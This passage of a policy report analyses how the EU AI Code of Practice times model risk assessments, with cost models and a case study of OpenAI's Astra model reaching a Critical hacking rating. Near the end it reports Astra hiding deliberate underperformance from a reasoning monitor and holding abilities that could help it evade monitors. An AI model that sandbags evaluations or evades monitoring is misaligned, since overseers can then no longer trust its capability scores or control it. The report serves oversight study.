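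The chapter requires testing in two stages. Throughout a model's life, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, which are probes as this report uses the term. They can be automated and need not meet the chapter's quality standards for full evaluations. The provider runs them at trigger points, which it may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to produce answers) or affordances, such as access to tools. It must also monitor the model after release and track serious incidents.

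If any of this gives cause for concern, the provider widens the assessment or moves to a full one. In a full assessment, it identifies the risks, analyses each with thorough evaluations, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The chapter has no formula for how worrying the results of a light test must be to trigger a wider or full assessment, though the calculation for the coding assistant would supply one.

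The chapter doesn't set the trigger points either. Under Measure 1.1, the provider must describe and justify them in its Framework, a document that explains how it manages risk. The provider gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. It must also review the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has good reason to think the Framework is inadequate.

### What requires a new full assessment after release

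By the time a model goes on sale, the provider must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update this report, on the basis of a new full assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the provider listed in advance has come about. Every Model Report must name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail.
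- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People's use of the model, or the systems they build it into, have changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Other developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

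These grounds cover much more than Anthropic's old fourfold compute trigger. A developer could have to run a full assessment after adding a search tool, even without retraining the model, or after finding a gap in the old tests, even if the model had not changed.

The calendar duty is narrower. It applies to models that are among the provider's most capable on the market, and it requires an updated report at least every six months. The provider can skip the update in three cases:

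- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every risk identified.

These exemptions remove only the duty to reassess on a fixed schedule, so a serious incident could still require a new assessment. A provider's weaker models and those it uses only internally have no fixed date for reassessment.

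If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for a new report. Only the six-month schedule limits how long it may take to become aware of them. With the illustrative figures, a crossing that only the scheduled assessments could reveal would cost about $136 million on average before anyone found it.

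### Safety margins and assessments that are still valid

The chapter requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, errors in the assessment such as weak elicitation, and people getting around safeguards. The buffer formula in the previous section has terms for growth and elicitation but none for safeguard failure, so a provider that relies heavily on its safeguards would need to add one.

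Other parts of the chapter supply some of the numbers. The provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories have discussed such forecasts in a taskforce run by the Commission. The AI Office could use the forecasts as a rough check on a provider's margin. If a provider estimates a 20% chance of reaching the next level within six months, a margin that assumes a 5% chance is probably too small.

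The provider does not have to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. This saves money and makes frequent testing more worthwhile. If reuse halved the price of a full assessment to $500,000, the best interval with a perfect test would fall from about 4.5 weeks to 3.2. But the provider might reuse an outdated result.

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models goes further. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a reference model on light benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the provider must not know of any other difference that would materially raise it. If each version served as the reference for the next, small gains could add up to a large one without a full assessment. The chapter prevents this by requiring that the reference model either has had a full assessment or was on the market before July 2025. The second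 option is a weakness because it allows an older reference model that has never had a full assessment under the Code. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

### When a model learns from its users

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for companies to adapt, quotes EU guidelines under which a model legally remains the same model if its provider keeps developing it after the main pretraining run. If a coding model like Composer came under the Code, months of learning from users would therefore not create a new model that automatically needs a new report. Someone would have to decide when the existing report no longer holds.

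The provider makes that decision. A regulator can later question whether it had "reasonable grounds", but the provider collects most of the evidence. The chapter offers some protection against a biased decision. A large provider is presumed to have divided responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of risk assessments does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

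The conditions that the provider lists in advance are the clearest evidence, because it cannot easily argue later that they don't matter. For example, it might state that its justification fails if the model scores five points higher on a set of hacking exercises than the last fully assessed version. If each version adds a tenth of a point, the model reaches that limit after 50 versions, or about ten days at Composer's top pace. The provider would then have to finish a full assessment before releasing a version beyond the limit, which could mean about four weeks without updates. If it kept releasing updates during the assessment, the model would gain another 13 points by the end.

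A limit of 30 points would let the provider release updates for about nine weeks before the same pause. The provider therefore has a commercial reason to choose a loose limit, or to describe the condition so vaguely that nobody can tell when the model has met it.

Learning through memory fits the rules less well. An agent might reorganise its notes every night and slowly get better at hacking without the provider releasing a new version, and it is unclear whether that improvement counts as a deliberate change. If it does not, the provider can wait to act until it notices the improvement. The provider must monitor the model in its own products, but it usually sees less of what happens in its customers' systems. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office has discussed with signatories how information about real-world use could support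 monitoring and risk assessment.

### METR's sample and the companies' own policies

METR's sample supplies the trigger points. A company that adopted it would run light tests each time effective compute doubled, after each phase of post-training, and before it gave the model new tools, opened it to more teams or used it for significant internal operations. It would also run a light test when the model showed new abilities on benchmarks. A full assessment would follow any material change, and the most capable models would have one every six months, with the Code's exemptions.

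If effective compute doubles every four months, as in the safety-buffer example, that trigger alone leads to only three light tests a year. The other triggers therefore matter more for a system that keeps learning. "After each post-training phase" is a poor fit for Composer because its training has no obvious end. Testing after a fixed number of updates would be easier to apply.

METR's sample also has a placeholder where the company should justify its trigger points. The August 2025 version describes safety margins in much the same words as the Code, without giving a number. It is more precise about capability thresholds. A model reaches the hacking threshold when it solves, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A company could add a margin by, for example, raising the alert when a model does the same on two-hour challenges. METR does not recommend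 the sample as a good policy or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Most companies' published policies are vaguer about timing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria. For full marks on evaluation frequency, a policy had to set and justify both a time interval and a trigger based on training compute. Another criterion covered gains from post-training, including whether the company leaves a justified margin for improvements made after an assessment. The table gives the scores of six companies that have signed the chapter.

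| Company | Evaluation frequency | Allowing for post-training gains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic earned its score with the rule it has since dropped, which combined a six-month interval with a fourfold rise in compute. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate models at least every six months, partly to measure gains from finetuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

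Stelling and colleagues also found that some promises had weakened. Google DeepMind said in version 2.0 of its framework that it "will" update its safety cases through further testing and revised threat models, but in version 3.0 it said only that it "may" update them if monitoring shows a need. As a signatory to the Code, Google must still reassess a model when new evidence undermines its justification.

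The scores measure published promises, and a company may test more often than it promises to. It may also have set trigger points in the Framework it gave the AI Office without publishing them. Signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET criticises this because it limits public scrutiny. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a zero in the table has no trigger points or has not published them.

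### Who should choose the trigger points

There are good reasons to let providers choose. They know how often their systems change and how much an assessment costs, and the Code's principle of proportionality links scrutiny to risk. A uniform rule could waste a lot of money. If one provider's weekly risk of a crossing is 0.1% instead of the illustrative 1%, its best testing interval is about 14 weeks. Making it test every 4.5 weeks would raise its expected yearly cost, including the harm from crossings, by about $5 million. A fixed compute multiple could also go out of date before anyone revised the Code. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years.

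However, the provider pays for every assessment, while other people suffer much of the harm from a missed crossing. Suppose the provider bears a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. An undetected crossing would then cost it $1 million a week instead of $10 million, and its cheapest interval with a perfect test would rise from 4.4 weeks to 13.8. By the time an assessment finds the crossing, the longer interval will, on average, have saved the provider about $10 million and cost everyone else about $43 million.

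The same provider would also respond to fewer warning signs. Twelve weeks before a scheduled assessment, it would test early only if the chance of a crossing were at least about 10%, while for society as a whole it makes sense to test at 1%. The provider can act on this preference without openly refusing to test, because it also decides what the light tests contain and which changes count as material.

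On the illustrative figures, a provider that bore 2.7% of the harm would choose to test every 26 weeks even without the six-month limit. The limit would force more frequent tests only on providers that bore a smaller share.

CSET notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that commercial interests could make them less cautious. It adds that providers must set their criteria in advance, so they cannot easily relax them just before a release. Trigger points written into a Framework similarly stop a provider from improvising an excuse, but the provider can still choose an insensitive trigger at the start.

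The duty to justify trigger points is a reasonable compromise. The AI Office could let each provider choose its own trigger points, but ask for the figures for assessment cost, weekly risk and harm behind its choice. A provider that accepted the illustrative cost and risk but tested every 26 weeks would have to defend a harm figure of about $270,000 a week, which the AI Office could compare with those of other providers. This would be better than imposing one compute multiple on everyone, provided the AI Office is able and willing to reject weak justifications.

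### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) explains that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

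Fines on that scale could outweigh the incentive to test too rarely. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, so even a 3.5% chance of the full fine would cancel the $10 million saving. But the Commission would first have to show that the company had broken a rule, which is difficult when the rule requires only "appropriate" trigger points.

Enforcement has begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on how sensitive trigger points should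 be, or to have penalised anyone for a late reassessment.

It also has few people to do the checking. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. If 15 companies each reported on one model every six months, the unit would receive 30 reports a year. If repeating each assessment took ten people four weeks, repeating them all would occupy about 27 people full time. The unit could more realistically read every justification and repeat a few tests. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

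American state laws affect timing mainly by holding developers to their own policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a missed assessment counted as one, the maximum fine would equal the illustrative price of the assessment. The law may also encourage vague promises, because a developer that never committed to an interval could not miss a deadline. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits could reveal whether a developer ran its assessments when its own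 triggers required them.

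## Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out: OpenAI's Astra in August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra when it had to decide how to act on an inconclusive result.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Staff had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level lower.

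A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

### Automated tests, deep dives and a lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tests behind such a finding. Staff run automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model before release. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The rarer "deep dives" check those results with slower methods, such as expert attacks, laboratory studies and outside evaluators.

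An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major changes in how a model is deployed, and small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant" gains. The last of these triggers, like Anthropic's current ones, works only if staff notice the gain. The framework no longer contains the 2023 rule of testing whenever effective compute doubles.

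OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's capability as a lower bound, because better software or prompts might draw out more. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but a low score is only weak evidence that it hasn't. The framework also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

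Astra scored 63% on a biology test of 60 questions about practical laboratory problems, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI used the higher figure and treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

### How much doubt is enough

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the company treats a model as having crossed the threshold unless evaluators show that the probability of a crossing is below some level. The company can therefore act without proof that the model has crossed.

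The right level depends on what a false positive costs. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a crossing that has not happened, and let *L* be the harm the maker avoids by acting now instead of waiting for better evidence. If the model has crossed, the maker will need the safeguards anyway, so acting now mostly brings that spending forward. The maker should treat the model as having crossed when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

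If better evidence would take four weeks, *L* is $40 million at the illustrative rate of $10 million a week. But that weekly rate was meant for a system in use, and an unreleased model can do less damage because the public cannot misuse it. The last column of the table assumes a tenth of the harm. The values of *F* are also invented.

| Cost of a false positive | Level for a model in use | Level for an unreleased model |
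|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2.4% | 20% |
| $5 million | 11% | 56% |
| $10 million | 20% | 71% |
| $40 million | 50% | 91% |

If a false positive costs no more than one full assessment, a 1-in-41 chance of a crossing is enough to act on for a model in use. If it costs $10 million and the model is unreleased, the maker should wait until a crossing is more likely than not, which is a much higher bar than "cannot rule out" suggests. A maker could sensibly hold back a release at a low probability of a crossing but require a higher one before stopping internal work. It can also lower *F* by pausing only the riskiest activities, as OpenAI did.

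These levels depend heavily on the harm figure. OpenAI's framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If an undetected crossing would cause a $200 billion disaster about once in 1,000 weeks, the expected harm is $200 million a week, and the level for a $10 million false positive falls to 1.2%.

A strict level also requires a very good test. In the earlier probe example, an alarm raised the chance of a crossing to 22%. To bring that below 2.4% with one clean result, a full assessment would have to find at least 91% of crossings. One that finds 80% would leave a chance of about 5%, too high to clear the model. If the level were 20%, a clean result from even a poor test would clear it. Companies with weak tests should therefore fail to rule out crossings more often than companies with strong ones.

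OpenAI does not name a probability level or explain why. Its frameworks leave the decision to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. One probable reason is that nobody could have confidently calculated the remaining probability of a crossing. To turn a test score into a probability, staff need to know how often models above the threshold reach that score, and OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before. Publishing a level would also let outsiders ask for the estimate behind each decision, which a company might prefer to avoid.

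The rule doesn't set a probability below which a crossing counts as ruled out, so it can be applied broadly or narrowly. No test can rule out a crossing with certainty, so a strict reading could apply the rule to every strong model. A company under pressure to release could decide that it had ruled out a crossing on much the same evidence. OpenAI could limit this discretion without naming a probability by stating in advance which results would clear a model. The governance framework already says that some evaluations can help rule out a crossing, but it does not specify the scores.

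Ruling out a crossing may get harder. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This made little difference to the hacking assessment, because Astra scored so highly. But if a later model could hide underperformance as well as Astra did, a low score would be weaker evidence that it was safe.

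### What acting on the finding cost

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over hacking concerns.

OpenAI was already slowing down after its models' breach of Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Earlier that week, a member of its technical staff had told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. The costs of the breach overlap with those of the Astra case, but OpenAI's posts make it possible to separate some of them.

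| Measure | Event it followed |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run put on hold | Both |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Astra finding |
| Monitoring of all Astra use involving tools, beyond training and evaluation | Astra finding |
| Release of Astra delayed by some weeks | Both |

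OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for slowing down. The company's September account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen the training systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. The release delay also had two causes. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident and that the company then took extra time over safety.

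On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety research into those environments first. OpenAI has not published the cost of these measures. The best clue is its estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If that work cost $5 million a week (an invented figure), monitoring would add $1 million a week, as much as running a full assessment every week at the illustrative price.

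A false positive can therefore cost far more than the test, and the maker should allow for that before ordering one. Suppose a full assessment fails to clear 10% of models that have not crossed, and each false positive costs $10 million. Testing such a model then carries an expected extra cost of $1 million, as much as the test itself. Eight weeks before a scheduled assessment, the minimum chance of a crossing needed to justify an early test rises from 1.6% to 3.1%. If each false positive costs $40 million, that minimum rises to 7.4%.

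The same expense lengthens the best fixed interval between tests, from about 4.5 weeks to 6.3 if the test never misses a crossing. A company can shorten the interval again by making a positive result cheaper to act on, for example by building secure test environments before it needs them. Such preparation would also have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, regardless of Astra's test results.

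### The final rating

On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The August finding was therefore a true positive by the company's judgement.

The automated tests could not have settled this alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

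In the deep dives, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a well-defended operating system, and let it use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, so a test with a one-day limit would have missed this. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

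Tests by outsiders gave more mixed results. The testing firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

That result casts some doubt on whether Astra crossed the threshold, which is defined by attacks on hardened targets. Test conditions may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI's expert-led tests had public internet access and Irregular's did not. If tests give only a lower bound on capability, one success by OpenAI's experts counts for more than Irregular's failures. But the definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has described expert-led successes against only one browser and one operating system. The Critical rating is reasonable on this evidence,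 though it still depends on judgement.

### Release without a new framework

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 despite a Critical rating, judging that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. The rating did change the conditions of release. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors also read the model's reasoning and can stop a task.

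Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops. These interruptions also belong in *F*, because wrongly rating a model Critical would cause them for no benefit.

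It is uncertain how well the monitoring works. The UK's AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitors, including a much greater capacity to solve problems without writing down its reasoning. AISI had little time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and did not test whether the model actually evades monitors.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had a stronger plan for this situation, which was to halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

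OpenAI listed new controls on August 7 and let work that met them continue. It could argue that this list was the missing specification, but outsiders cannot check that because OpenAI has not published a general Critical standard. In August it promised to develop its Preparedness Framework further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, offers initial guidelines and says that a framework to codify them is still in progress. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework.

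It is also unclear how the people who apply the framework are organised. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. This matters more for a rule that rests on expert judgement than for a fixed compute trigger, because the experts need enough time and independence to exercise that judgement.

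### How long the crossing went unnoticed

OpenAI staff reached their conclusion on the evening of August 6, and the company announced restrictions the next day. If it had waited for the final rating, it would have acted 25 days later. At the illustrative $10 million a week, that delay would have cost about $36 million for a model in use, or $3.6 million if the harm were a tenth as large.

The Astra case is much less informative about detection delay, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra crossed the threshold or when staff had last tested it. Astra might have crossed it days or months before the August evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rating does not narrow this down, since Astra is a different model and OpenAI may have been training it at the same time.

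The speed of earlier progress at least shows that long gaps between tests would have been risky. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on one set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, with a newer model. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out Critical. If a company tested every six months, its models could have gone from one level to the next between two tests. However, these dates are when OpenAI made its judgements, so the actual crossings may have been closer together or further apart.

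The finding seems to have come too late for OpenAI's plans. In December 2025 the company was already preparing as though each new model could reach High. But it was still strengthening its safeguards for Critical after the finding, and it had not produced the promised update to its framework. A safety buffer might have given it time to finish both.

OpenAI could estimate the detection delay if it still has earlier versions of Astra saved during training. Staff could run the August evaluations on each version, find the first one for which they cannot rule out a crossing, and repeat the expert-led attacks on the versions around it.
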